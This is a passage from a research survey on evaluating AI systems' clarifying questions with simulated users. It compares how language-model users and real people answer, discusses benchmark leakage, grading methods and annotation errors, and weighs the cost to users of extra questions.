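A simulated user that follows this rule cannot leak information, because it never writes its own replies. The prompt also contains the final answer, which the rule never needs, so a model that broke the rule could reveal it. But the rule brings back the main weakness of turn-level scoring, because the system's question again has to match a reference. GPT-4o compares their meanings, whereas turn-level scoring counts shared words. If the system asks a sensible question that differs from the recorded one, it has to answer without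 the missing information.

In one of the PACIFIC conversations that Su and Healey reproduce, the recorded reply doesn't match the clarifying question. The user asks for the percentage change in stock-based compensation between 2018 and 2019. The document has two tables, one dividing compensation by type of award, such as stock options, and the other by category of expense, such as research. The recorded question is "What type of stock based compensation are you asking about?", and the recorded reply is "Sales and marketing", which is a category of expense.

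The question "Which category of expense do you mean?" is better worded, but GPT-4o might decide that it doesn't match. "Do you mean stock options, stock awards or purchase rights?" is closer to the recorded wording, although none of its options is what the user wants. A system that asked whether the user meant total compensation would probably get "irrelevant", though the total is a natural reading of the request.

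The matching rule makes it harder to interpret Su and Healey's main result, the low accuracy of their trained models after a clarifying question (28% for Llama and 18% for Qwen, against 38% and 36% on clear turns). Suppose that a model always fails after "irrelevant" and otherwise answers as well as it does on clear turns. Then about a quarter of Llama's questions and half of Qwen's would have to draw "irrelevant" to produce the whole shortfall. These shares are plausible for small models, but we can't tell from the scores how many of the rejected questions were bad and how many were merely different. To find out, someone would need to count the "irrelevant" replies and read a sample of the questions that drew them.

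### How strict should the simulated user be?

A simulated user that reveals more than it was asked mostly helps systems that ask poor questions, because even a poor question can draw out useful information. One that answers only the questions annotators anticipated mostly hurts systems that ask good but unexpected ones. This second error probably becomes the more serious as systems improve, because a capable system is more likely to notice an ambiguity that the annotators missed.

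Benchmarks differ on which questions are legitimate. The instructions for grading BIRD-Interact's simulated user describe questions like "Which column" as usually unanswerable, on the reasonable grounds that they ask for the solution. Yet Huo and colleagues' examples of effective communication include a system that asks whether to use the maintenance cost or the replacement cost and gives the column name for each. ABISS treats such a question as relevant if choosing between the columns resolves the ambiguity. That seems the better rule, since a user who knows nothing about databases can still say which cost they meant.

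An undeserved refusal also matters because systems seldom recover from one. In ABISS, when the simulated user had labelled a system's first question irrelevant, the system later asked a relevant one only 17% of the time, and after a technical first question it did so 7% of the time. A person who didn't understand a question might ask what the system meant, giving it another chance.

Even a simulated user that reveals only what it was asked can give away too much if the system may ask unlimited questions. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Correctness* with BIRD-Interact's simulated user and Claude Opus 4.8 as the system. They used 171 tasks that the system could solve when it had every clarification in advance. The system got 64.9% right when told to ask two questions before answering and 88.9% when told to ask ten. When told to ask ten, it asked on average 4.8 questions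 about listed ambiguities, 2.9 about answerable but unimportant details and 1.8 that the user could not answer.

A simulated user who patiently answers ten questions is generous, even if each reply is fair. Limiting or counting the questions is a better remedy than making each reply less informative, which would also hurt a system that asks one good question.

Li and colleagues also propose a score that, unlike AskBench's coverage score, leakage cannot easily inflate. They count a conversation as a grounded success only if the final query is correct and the system asked about every listed ambiguity. If the simulated user volunteers the year, the system may still answer correctly, but it gets no credit for having asked. When their system could decide how much to ask, it wrote a correct query for 74.3% of tasks but asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities on average.

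Grounded success has a milder form of the drawback in Su and Healey's rule, because a system that correctly infers an ambiguous detail from the database loses credit for not asking about it. Grounded success is best read next to the plain trajectory-level score, since the gap between them shows how many right answers came from somewhere other than the system's questions.

The "Could you tell me more?" system could also serve as a practical check, because an evaluator can run it against any simulated user. Two other runs are needed for comparison. In one, the system has to answer without asking, which gives a floor. In the other, it has the clarification from the start, which gives a ceiling. The share of conversations in which the vague question draws out the missing information is then roughly

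*p* = (score of the vague system − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

ABISS already includes both comparison runs. When systems knew what kind of ambiguity they faced, they wrote a correct query for 20.3% of the ambiguous requests in one dataset without asking, 64.6% in conversation, and 72.4% when told the user's meaning in advance. If a system that asked only "Could you tell me more?" scored 46% on that dataset, *p* would be about one half. An evaluator would not necessarily want *p* to be zero, because a person who hears that question will sometimes mention the year.

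## Do simulated users answer as people do?

Even a simulated user that reveals only what it was asked may not answer as a person would. If a system asks "Which year are you asking about?", a language model that has been told the user's goal will almost always give the year, such as "2018". A person may misread the question, not know the answer, answer only part of it or give up. A simulated user that never does these things makes the system's task easier than it would be in real use.

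### How people answer clarifying questions

The most direct evidence comes from conversational search. In *An In-depth Investigation of User Response Simulation for Conversational Search*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) sorted the 5,273 question-answer pairs in Qulac's training set by type of answer. About 58% of the answers were a form of "no", 18% a form of "yes" and 20% open answers. In the remaining 4%, the person didn't know or found the question irrelevant.

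A "no" to a clarifying question helps more when the person also says what they want. One person in Qulac wanted to register for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and was asked about San Antonio International Airport, whose code is also SAT. The person answered only "No," which rules out one reading and leaves all the others. Someone else, asked whether "defender" meant a television series, replied that they were looking for software named Defender, which makes the intended meaning clear. Wang and colleagues could not predict which kind of answer a person would give, because people with the same goal answered the same question both ways.

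Short answers are common enough to matter. Sekulić et al. (2024), in *Estimating the Usefulness of Clarifying Questions and Answers for Conversational Search*, judged a sample of exchanges from ClariQ and found that in 32% neither the question nor the answer was useful, as when the system asked about a shop's opening hours and the person said "No." In another 53%, only the answer was useful, typically a "no" followed by what the person did want.

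Language models give more information in their answers than people do. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the same questions, and none of the 100 replies they read was a bare "yes" or "no". In one case, the system asked someone looking for a newspaper's sports section which medium they preferred the newspaper in. The person wrote "I don't understand", while GPT-4 replied that either a physical or a digital format would do.

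These habits raise the system's score. Wang and colleagues ran a search with each kind of reply and measured nDCG@1, which counts only the first result.

| Reply to the clarifying question | nDCG@1 on Qulac |
|---|---|
| None (original request only) | 0.133 |
| A person's answer | 0.198 |
| GPT-4's answer | 0.211 |
| Answer from a small model trained on people's answers | 0.215 |
| The goal, copied word for word | 0.216 |

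The questions were the same for every kind of reply, so the differences come from the replies alone. GPT-4's answers improved the search by 0.078 and people's by 0.065, so the simulated user overstated the benefit of asking by about a fifth. Replies that simply copied out the goal, whatever the system asked, are the most extreme form of leakage, and they gave the best search results. Crowd workers rated these replies the most relevant and the least natural.

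A full reply can also make up for a bad question. *Analysing the Effect of Clarifying Questions on Document Ranking in Conversational Search* (2020) reports that a simple search method could benefit from the person's answer even after a misleading question. A simulated user that always explains itself will therefore make poor questions look better more often than people do.

The workers who wrote Qulac's answers could see the goal as they wrote. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) tested whether people answer correctly from memory. They showed each participant a product description, removed it, and had a system ask questions of the form "Is [feature] relevant to the product you are looking for?" The participant could answer yes, no or not sure. Two similar experiments in *Learning to Ask* (2024) and *Towards Question-based Recommender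 Systems* (2020) also compared people's answers with the product's description.

| Experiment | People | Correct | Not sure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, system given the correct answers | 53 | 73.1% | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Zou and colleagues, system given people's own answers | 48 | 78.3% | 9.5% | 12.2% |
| *Learning to Ask* | 26 | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* | 21 | 95% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

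The questions may have caused much of the error. Zou and colleagues found that a small set of questions drew almost only wrong answers, probably because those questions were ambiguous. The participants were also looking for a product assigned to them, whereas a person who actually wants IMFT's liabilities for 2018 is less likely to get the year wrong.

Still, errors at these rates would lower scores a good deal. Suppose a system asks the IMFT user "Do you mean 2019?" and reads the table perfectly. If the simulated user always answers correctly, the system scores 100%. If users answered like the people in the second row, it would find the right year 78.3% of the time and could guess correctly in half of the "not sure" cases, for a total of about 83%. If a request were missing four such items, the system would get them all right about 48% of the time.

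In Zou and colleagues' study, conversations were also longer and more tiring when the system had to work with participants' real answers. When it received the correct answer whatever the participant said, as it would from an ideal simulated user, participants answered 11.4 questions per product on average, 14% said they stopped because they were tired of answering, and 84% found the system helpful. With their real answers, they answered 21 questions on average, 34% said they stopped for that reason, and 66% found it helpful. Different people took part in each condition, but the gap is large.

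People can also decline to answer. The survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) notes that users of an ordinary search page can skip a clarifying question and go straight to the results, and that more specific questions are more likely to engage them. Scripted refusals, such as "That is irrelevant" in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), are replies to bad questions, but a person may also leave a good one unanswered.

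### Customer-service conversations

Two experiments have compared people with simulated users on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. τ-bench tests whether a system completes a task, so it provides only indirect evidence about clarifying questions.

In each of the 165 tasks (115 for a shop and 50 for an airline), a language model plays a customer with written instructions. One customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but would rather exchange only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. The system being tested talks to the customer, looks up records and changes orders, and must follow the company's policies. A program then checks whether the final database matches the expected one. The system asks many questions, but often to identify the customer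 or confirm a change rather than to settle an ambiguity.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The system they talked to was GPT-5.2, which also had conversations on the same tasks with 31 simulated users. Four of the simulated users were models trained specifically to imitate users or write like people.

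The simulated users wrote longer, politer turns than people did, with more details in each. They also expressed uncertainty too often or too rarely. The table shows some of the clearest differences for GPT-4o and for UserLM-8B, one of the four specially trained models.

| Behaviour | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
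| Order numbers, email addresses and similar, per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Turns expressing certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |

For clarification, people's short turns probably matter most. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the system asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The person typed only a name and postcode, and answered "I am not sure" when the system later asked which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns to finish and GPT-4o needed three. Zhou and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the pattern, so it may not be typical.

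The same habits appear in more open-ended conversations. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 146 people with simulated users as both planned trips, meals, gifts or a course of study with an assistant. People wrote about 37 tokens per turn and the simulated users about 178. The simulated users were polite in 99.8% of conversations and people in 4.7%. People more often built up their request step by step, while the simulated users tended to ask for a complete plan at the start. The two groups didn't always talk to the same assistant, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

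### A single index of similarity

Zhou and colleagues average six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four scores compare the behavior of people and simulated users on style, the amount of information they give, clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth compares the system's success rates with the two groups, and the sixth compares the groups' ratings of the conversations.

For each behaviour, they take the simulated user's rate *M* and the human rate *H* and calculate

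similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*)

which is 100 when the rates are equal. For politeness, GPT-4o's 49.0% against people's 15.3% gives 100 × 30.6 ÷ 64.3, or about 48. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, has an index of 76.0. People score 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compare separate groups of them with one another.

Newer models don't necessarily simulate users more realistically. Gemini 3.1 Pro has an index of 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash has an index of 74.7.

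The clarification score measures the user's own attempts to clarify, so its name is misleading here. It combines how often the user expresses uncertainty or certainty, pushes back, asks what the system means, and asks for information. People score 88.0, and the simulated users range from 38.5 to 83.1. A simulated user could score 100 and still answer the system's questions more fully and accurately than a person would.

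The formula also heavily penalises small differences in rare behaviours. In a set of 50 tasks, people asked the system for clarification in 0.8% of their turns, and GPT-5-mini never did. It would score 0 on that behaviour, although the rates differ by less than one percentage point. It would score 40 on politeness, where its rate was 44% and people's was 11%.

### Does it change the success rate?

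The system completed 63.6% of the tasks with people as customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models as customers, and the highest rate with a simulated user was 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the system.

The system succeeded less often with the four specially trained models than with people, but that doesn't make these models more realistic. Zhou and colleagues think they were bad at following complicated task instructions, and the models' low index scores (46.9 to 67.2) fit that explanation.

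The human figure may be too high. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that a language model judged to be responsible role-playing, which included following the instructions with reasonable effort. On 51 conversations that one of the researchers had also labelled, this filter rejected 9 of the 11 labelled poor and 6 of the 40 labelled good. The filter is sensible for removing spam, but it probably also removed some people who were careless in the ways real customers are. τ-bench's automatic check of whether a task succeeded also often differs from people's judgment, so these percentages measure agreement with the recorded outcome.

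An average success rate can look right even when the simulation is wrong about individual tasks. Calibration error measures this by grouping tasks by difficulty and comparing the success rates within each group:

calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* × |success with people at level *i* − success with simulated users at level *i*|

Here *wᵢ* is the share of conversations at difficulty level *i*. In an invented example, half the tasks are hard and half are easy. A system succeeds on 30% of the hard tasks and 70% of the easy ones with people, and on 10% and 90% with simulated users. The average success rate is 50% in both cases, but the calibration error is 20 percentage points.

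In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used this measure on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the system. To choose them, they ran retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then picked three at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did four tasks each.

For participants in the United States, the calibration error was 15.1 points. The system succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and with only 39.0% of people on tasks where it had succeeded with the simulated user 60% of the time. The simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct it.

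Part of the first error comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. A system that succeeds on a task one time in five will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. Some of the "0%" tasks were probably like this, and the system would have done better on them in a second run with the same simulated user. The error on moderate tasks is harder to explain this way. The average success rate across all 115 retail tasks was about 68%, so a second run should move the 60% group up, away from the human result.

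Even a perfect simulated user would have some calibration error, because success rates from a limited number of conversations are noisy. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the error between groups of people was 8.1 points. The two experiments used different tasks and difficulty groups, but 8.1 is a better baseline than zero for judging the 15.1-point error.

Agents can also have similar success rates with simulated users and with people even when the two behave differently. In Zhou and colleagues' results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, as low as that between groups of people, but an index of only 60.3. An evaluator who only needs success rates could reasonably prefer it to DeepSeek-V3.1, which behaved more like people but had an error of 11.9 points. The choice is less clear for evaluating clarifying questions, because success on τ-bench depends on much besides how the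 customer answers questions.

The choice of model to play the user can change the result considerably. With the system fixed, Seshadri and colleagues got success rates of 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard deviation of the four rates is about 4 points. Other tasks may be less sensitive. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of tool use with a simulated user, reports standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 on two scores when different models played the user for a system built on GPT-5.5. But a small spread is weak evidence that any simulated user matches people, because simulated users can share the same unrealistic habits.

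The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. With simulated users, they blamed the system alone for 49% of the failures and the user alone for 40%. With people, they blamed the system alone for 24% and the user alone for 62%. People misunderstood things or did only part of what the instructions said. A system that checks doubtful replies would help such users, but tests with a simulated user that seldom makes mistakes would show little of this benefit.

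### Differences between groups of people

Simulated users have no single human success rate to match. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English in the United States. Their participants in the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34.

| Group | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
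| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

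The two American groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the experiment can't show that dialect itself caused the gap. The system sometimes performed the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, which suggests that it had trouble understanding people. Clarifying questions are supposed to settle such details. These errors occurred in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English, and 32.2% of those with the simulated user, so the simulated user's rate describes neither group well.

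### Making simulated users more realistic

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how people behave. Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to write a persona prompt telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. In a test on 50 tasks, polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and reactions to errors became less human. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a small first experiment rather than proof that prompting can't work.

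Seshadri and colleagues also got mixed results. Limiting the simulated user's politeness reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points and for Indian participants by 6.2, but raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. Giving the simulated user a name and city from the participant's country reduced the error for India by 7.9 points and raised it for Kenya by 8.6. Some of these changes may be noise. The politeness instruction moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level, but with only five runs per task, a few would probably have moved without it.

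Personas tend to change what a simulated user says more than how it says it. *User Simulation in Practice* (Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task in which GPT-4.1 played nine users with different interests and backgrounds. All nine wrote in much the same style. At the end of conversations, the simulated user sometimes offered to answer more of the system's questions or thanked it for its curiosity.

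A more promising use of personas is to report results for each one separately. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) derives three personas from recorded conversations between software developers and coding assistants. In its benchmark, a system has to turn a vague idea for a game, app or website into a full list of requirements. Conversations with expert users were short and efficient, vague users kept talking but revealed little, and users who changed their requirements often revealed new information late. Systems performed quite differently with each persona. An average over the three would hide these differences, and it would be realistic only if the mix of personas matched the system's real users.

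Training on human replies gets closer to human behaviour than prompting does. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained a small model on Qulac's answers and found that it often answered yes when the person had said no, or the reverse. They then added a classifier that chooses the type of answer before the model writes it, which cut wrong types from 34% to 12% of the replies that least resembled the human ones. They also trained one model on replies of one or two words and another on longer replies, so an evaluator could test a system with both terse and talkative simulated users.

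In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained simulated users cope with a system unlike those in their training data. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with one of two assistants. One was helpful, and the other was deliberately confusing and searched the catalogue badly. They built three simulated users from Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, the second was also shown the three most similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was trained on the human conversations.

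None of the simulated users passed for human. Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell simulated conversations from human ones, and it was right 99% of the time. On average, it gave simulated conversations a 0.4% chance of being human. Even a program that looked only at single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. Such classifiers can detect differences that don't affect an evaluation, like flawless grammar, so a low score doesn't show that the simulated users' answers are misleading.

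The more useful test was how the simulated users reacted to the bad assistant. Meshi and colleagues gave the two data-driven versions only conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. Like people, both became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations. The prompt-only version adapted much less. In a separate summary, *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe it as unnaturally polite and patient. The experiment covers only one kind of bad assistant and one kind of shopping, and the frustration estimates come from a language model that tends to exaggerate differences between the assistants.

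Evaluators of clarifying questions could use the same design. They would collect people's replies to a good question and a poor one about the same request, then check whether the poor question worsens the simulated user's replies as much as it worsens people's.

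## Is the recorded goal the right target?

A simulated conversation doesn't need a recorded question or reply, but trajectory-level scoring still compares the system's output with a recorded answer, such as $1,305 for the IMFT request. The comparison comes at the system's last reply instead of its first. If the annotator recorded a wrong answer, or only one of several right ones, the score is still unreliable.

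### Three assumptions about the record

Chen and colleagues name three assumptions as their main limitation: that clarification is objectively needed, that the recorded questions are appropriate, and that the recorded answers are correct. Turn-level and trajectory-level scores depend on these assumptions to different degrees.

Action accuracy is valid only if there is an objective answer to whether a request needs clarification. A trajectory-level score depends less on this, because a needless question doesn't lower it, but a wrong label can still affect it indirectly. If Abg-CoQA's annotators missed an ambiguity, the request has only one recorded goal, and a system that correctly answers the other reading loses marks.

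Whether the recorded questions are appropriate matters most in turn-level evaluation, which scores a system on how closely its questions resemble them. In a simulated conversation, the system asks its own question, and the recorded one affects the evaluation only through the summary of what the user wanted.

Simulation does not correct wrong recorded answers. These errors also distort training, because ACT rewards a question only if the conversation it starts reaches the recorded answer. Chen and colleagues warn that crowdsourced conversations are often noisy, and that a model trained on them can learn to ask unnecessary questions.

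### One loss, written two ways

In one of the PACIFIC errors that Chen and colleagues print, the recorded answer is too narrow. The user asks, "What was the net profit/(loss) after tax?" The text of the accounts gives a rounded figure, "$(9.8) million", where the parentheses mark a loss. The table gives the same loss in thousands, (9,819), next to 6,639, which is apparently the previous year's profit.

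Two versions of Zephyr, each trained on 50 conversations, received this request. The version with supervised tuning answered "$(9,819)" at once. The ACT version asked which year the user meant, learned from the simulated user that it was FY19, and gave the same answer. The recorded answer is the phrase from the text, which has 9.8 instead of 9,819, so both replies get a DROP F1 of 0.

PACIFIC accepts a table figure without a unit in one conversation and rejects it in the other. A strict reader could object that "$(9,819)" has no unit and literally means less than ten thousand dollars, but the same objection applies to PACIFIC's own answer to the IMFT request, "$1,305", since no memory-chip manufacturer has total liabilities that small.

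Someone who wanted the 2019 loss would probably have been satisfied with either reply. The ACT version's question was also sensible, since the table covers two years. But the question scored no better than a reply that misread the table and reported the profit would have.

One case does not show how often this happens. The remedy is to record every acceptable form of the answer. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark called RegretBench, which lists one or more accepted wordings of the answer for each possible reading of a request.

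### Ways to grade the final answer

Evaluators mostly choose among four methods, and each makes different mistakes.

| Method | Right answers that can lose marks | Wrong answers that can gain marks |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | the same fact in other words or units | a list that includes the right answer |
| Embedding similarity | a correct answer much longer or shorter than the reference | the answer to a different reading of the request |
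| Running the query | the right rows with an extra column, or any correct query where the recorded one is faulty | a faulty query that happens to return the right rows |
| Model as judge | whatever the judge misunderstands | a wrong answer that the judge finds convincing |

Word overlap is mostly too strict. *PEDANTS* (2024) examined 63 answers on which people disagreed with exact matching, the strictest form of word overlap. People had accepted about 90% of them. Word overlap can also be too generous, as another PACIFIC error shows. A user asks in which year investments were higher, and the table gives 1,216.0 for 2019 and 1,212.9 for 2018. The ACT version answered with both years. Chen and colleagues rightly mark this as wrong, but DROP F1 would give it half marks even though it doesn't tell the user which year was higher.

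Embedding similarity copes better with rewording. Risch and colleagues found its advantage clearest when the two answers share no words. Their best model was usually one that reads both answers together, whereas Chen and colleagues embed each answer separately. *PEDANTS* reports that such metrics struggle with terms that have similar embeddings but different meanings. This matters for clarification, because a system that misunderstands the user usually gives the right kind of answer about the wrong year or person.

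Running the query avoids questions of wording, but it can reward a mistake by chance. For example, a query that counts all singers when the user wanted only French ones gives the right number if every singer in the test database is French.

A more serious problem is that the recorded query may be wrong. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026), SQL experts checked two popular benchmarks with the help of an AI reviewer and found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% in Spider 2.0-Snow. In one example, the user wants enrolment for grades 1 to 12, but the recorded query uses a column that includes kindergarten. The percentages also include examples where the request has several reasonable readings, so the recorded query is not wrong in every case.

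Jin and Zhu then corrected 100 BIRD examples and tested 16 systems on both versions. One system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. Neither benchmark they checked tests clarification, and AmbigSQL comes from the original Spider, which they did not check. But AmbigSQL treats every Spider request as clear and every Spider query as correct, so it would inherit any errors in either. *NL2SQLBench* (2026), which also found faulty recorded queries in BIRD, recommends comparing a system's query with several acceptable ones.

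A language model as judge could recognise that $(9,819) thousand and $(9.8) million are the same loss. It could also give full marks to a reply that states IMFT's liabilities for both years, if its instructions allow that. The score then depends on the judge. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing a judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people before relying on it. In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026), the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generates the clarifying questions and judges the result, which makes the judge hard to trust. The judge also compares the result with a recorded version of the request, so its score still depends on that record being right.

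No method of grading the final answer can detect a lucky guess, because a system that guesses 2018 writes the same "$1,305" as one that asked. Only the design of the test can guard against lucky guesses, for example by running each Abg-CoQA request against every recorded goal.

Benchmarks that check a database at the end of the conversation have a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues found that a system that returns only empty replies passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than a system built on GPT-4o. Some customers in these tasks want something the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 24 airline tasks in the successor, τ²-bench, require no change to the database, and that a system that does nothing gets full marks on 23 of them.

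### Where people and the automatic check disagree

Zhou and colleagues asked the people who played τ-bench's customers whether the system had completed their task. Of the conversations that failed the automatic check, people judged 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. With 495 conversations and a pass rate of 63.6%, these percentages give approximately the following counts.

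| | People: successful | People: unsuccessful or partly successful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passed | 211 | 104 | 315 |
| Check failed | 127 | 53 | 180 |
| Total | 338 | 157 | 495 |

The overall success rates are close, at 68% according to people and 64% according to the check, but the two judgments differ in 231 conversations (47%). People were even slightly more likely to report success when the system had failed the check (71%) than when it had passed (67%).

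The check requires one exact final state of the database, so it fails a system that solves the problem in another acceptable way. It also passes correct refusals. Of the conversations where people said the system had clearly explained that a policy prevented it from helping, 81% passed. Some of the 104 are probably refusals of this kind, and in those the check's result and the customer's judgment may each be correct by its own standard.

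People playing customers can also misjudge success, for example by overlooking that the system returned the wrong item, which the check would catch. The 47% therefore measures disagreement between people and the check, not the check's error rate. But the disagreement is high enough that a small difference in automatic scores is weak evidence of which system customers would find more successful.

GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations and showed a different bias. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded, but much more lenient about quality. Its ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point scale for how human-like the system seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for whether the customer would use the system again. An evaluator who asks a model how pleasant a clarification was will probably get too favourable an answer.

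### What asking costs the user

The survey by Zhou and colleagues also asked whether the system asked too many clarifying questions and how much effort it took to answer them. A trajectory-level score doesn't include these factors, although either could change which system is better.

Suppose system A confirms several details before it answers anything, even when the request is clear. It asks 2 questions per request on average and gets 90% of its final answers right. System B asks only when something seems to be missing. It averages 0.5 questions and gets 84% right. Let λ be the accuracy a user would give up to avoid one question, so that

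adjusted score = accuracy − λ × average number of questions

| λ | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The order reverses at λ = 0.04, which is the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in questions (0.06 ÷ 1.5). B is better for a user who would accept more than four extra wrong answers per hundred requests to avoid one question per request. The trajectory-level score corresponds to λ = 0, which describes a user who doesn't mind questions.

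Questions also differ in how much they annoy people. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives each question a penalty of one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. A language model rates readability and worth. If A's 1.5 extra questions were all easy to read but pointless, each would get a penalty of two units, and the order would already reverse at λ = 0.02.

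To test this measure, two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations, with the same number of questions in both conversations of a pair. Leaving out ties, they found the conversation that scored higher on the measure more tiring 75% of the time. In another 60 pairs, where the number of questions differed, they found the conversation with more questions more tiring only 62.5% of the time. The annotators read the conversations but didn't answer the questions themselves, so the evidence about users' own effort is indirect.

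Systems differ greatly in how much they gain by asking questions. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and scored 5.5 points higher than when it could not ask. GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points.

Penalizing systems for asking questions does reverse the ranking of some real ones. In RegretBench, Ta and colleagues give a system 1 for identifying what the user meant, then subtract penalties for the text it writes and for unhelpful questions. With reasoning switched off, Grok 4.1 Fast identified the meaning more often than DeepSeek V4 Flash (79.9% against 75.4%) but had a lower net score (0.567 against 0.624). Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 were both right about 79% of the time, but their net scores were 0.439 and 0.658. These results depend on the size of the penalties Ta and colleagues chose, and the penalty for text covers the final answer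 as well as the questions. They note that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when mistakes are serious. If evaluations report accuracy and the number of questions separately, along with the λ at which two systems tie, readers can apply their own penalty.

A final-answer score reflects some of the harm from excessive questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), raising the limit on questions from zero to a moderate number increased task success from about 15% to over 21%, but raising it further did not help and sometimes reduced success. The likely reason is that long, repetitive conversations confuse the system. However, the score does not reflect the user's annoyance.

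Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. Half of the participants answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks.

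People who had answered questions were more satisfied than those who had not, and spent less time reviewing the recommendation (55 seconds against 81). They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, against 39% in the other group. They accepted 60% when the fault was in the part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Their recommendations also fitted their stated preferences, so the questions alone may not explain the whole difference between the groups. A wrong answer gets a trajectory-level score of zero whether or not a question came before it, but users are less likely to reject it after a question.

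## Can simulated users put systems in the right order?

Scores from simulated users poorly predict how well a system will do with people, so evaluators often make the weaker claim that the scores still rank systems correctly.

Let *h* be a system's score with people, *s* its score with simulated users, and *b* the bias, so that *s* = *h* + *b*. For two systems A and B,

*s*(A) − *s*(B) = [*h*(A) − *h*(B)] + [*b*(A) − *b*(B)]

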